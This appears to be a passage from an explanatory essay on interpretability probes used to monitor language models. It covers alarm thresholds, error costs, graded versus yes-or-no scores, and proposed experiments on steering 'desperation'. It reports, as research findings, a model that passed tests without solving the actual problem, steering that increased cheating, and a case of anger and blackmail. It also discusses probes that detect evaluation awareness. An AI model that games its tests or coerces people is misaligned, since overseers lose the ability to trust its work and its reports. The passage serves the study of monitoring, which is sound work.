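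### Decisions and warnings

The best argument for yes-or-no readings is that someone has to decide whether to send an answer or hold it back. A fixed rule also has error rates that others can check. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and misses 10 dangerous conversations. The company using the monitor can estimate from these figures how many reviewers it needs.

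If the score is a well-calibrated probability p, costs can determine the threshold. Let M be the cost of missing a false answer and F the cost of checking a true one. Checking is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing an error costs nine times as much as a needless check, the company should check every answer that scores above 0.1. This threshold makes sense only if the score measures confidence that the answer is wrong. If the score measures degree, 0.1 means that the answer is slightly wrong, and the company needs to know how much harm a slight error does.

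Researchers often choose thresholds without considering how serious each kind of error is. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the share of tests correctly detected minus the share of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. This gives both error rates equal weight, regardless of how rare tests are or how serious each kind of error is. A threshold may also not work in other settings. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* warns that its own threshold is specific to one model, subject area and probe.

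Graded scores can give earlier warning than yes-or-no alarms. In one programming transcript from Sofroniew and colleagues, the "desperate" score rose as attempts kept failing, before the model settled on a solution that passed the tests without solving the actual problem. An alarm with too high a threshold would have missed the rise. Reviewers may not see it in the text either, since steering towards desperation increased cheating even in transcripts with no visible emotion. Graded scores also let reviewers start with the highest-scoring of the 1,089 alarms.

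Neither argument depends on what the network represents. Doctors prescribe drugs above a certain blood pressure, although blood pressure is continuous, and a weather forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, although it will either rain or not. So it makes sense to record the full score and apply a threshold only when a decision is needed. But a company still needs to know which of the three readings is right, because it has to choose between rewording an answer, looking something up and doing nothing.

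### Tests that could decide

Researchers could test the falsehood probe by varying degree, confidence and prominence one at a time. To vary degree, they could use statements about heights that are wrong by 1, 10 or 50 per cent. To vary confidence, they could use a statement that gives an exact date and include ten records in the prompt, of which two, five or eight contradict that date. To vary prominence, they could keep every statement true and change how often the surrounding text mentions lying. A score that rises only in the first set measures degree, while a score that rises in all three mixes degree, confidence and prominence.

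Modell's Manifold Probe could show how a network grades a property, because it learns which function of a value is easiest to read from the activations. That function should be nearly flat before and after a single jump if the network treats the property as yes-or-no, and should keep rising if it treats the property as graded. Modell says emotion may be a continuous concept, but tested the probe only on dates and places.

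In a dose-response test, researchers should steer one prompt at a time and record the distribution of responses at each steering strength. For desperation, a medium strength should produce many mildly desperate responses if the concept is graded, or a mixture of calm and very desperate ones if it is yes-or-no. Researchers should also rate the emotion in the text, so that a case like anger and blackmail doesn't mislead them, and compare the results with steering in random directions.

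Researchers could also move an activation from calm to desperate in small steps at an early layer and look for plateaus like those in the weekday ring. Two flat regions with a sharp change between them would suggest a switch, more than two would suggest several states, and steady change would suggest a scale. If the direction varies between clusters, as it seems to for corrigibility, they would need to repeat the test in each one.

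A straight path might pass through activations that never occur naturally, so researchers should also collect texts about mildly desperate people and see where the activations from those texts fall. They would have to plot individual texts rather than averages, as with the sentences that named two weekdays.
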